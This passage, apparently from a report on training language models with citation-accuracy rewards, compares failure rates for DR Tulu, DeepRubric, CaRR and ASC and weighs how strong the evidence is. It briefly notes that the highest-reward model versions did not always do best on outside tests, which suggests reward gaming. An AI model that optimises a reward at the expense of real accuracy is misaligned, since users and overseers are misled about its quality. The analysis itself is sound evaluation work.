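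| DeepRubric, 140 steps | A citation that fails the precision check | 16.1% | 8.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| CaRR | A fully named statement that the cited pages do not support | 22.5% | 19.5% | Language model |
| ASC, Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5 | An authored sentence that the passages do not support | 33.2% | 24.8% | People |

The failure rate fell most in DR Tulu, from about one citation in three to one in eleven. DeepRubric started at a much lower rate than DR Tulu and ended at a similar one. These are the most relevant figures, but a language model scored the citations, and neither project shows that the citation reward caused the improvement. Shao and colleagues also found that the versions with the highest training reward did not always do best on outside tests, so a rising reward is weak evidence of improvement by itself.

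The ASC result is smaller but better established, because people confirmed it and the comparison with other rewards shows which parts of the method mattered. However, it concerns whether sentences are supported, and a model can still cite the wrong passage for a supported sentence.
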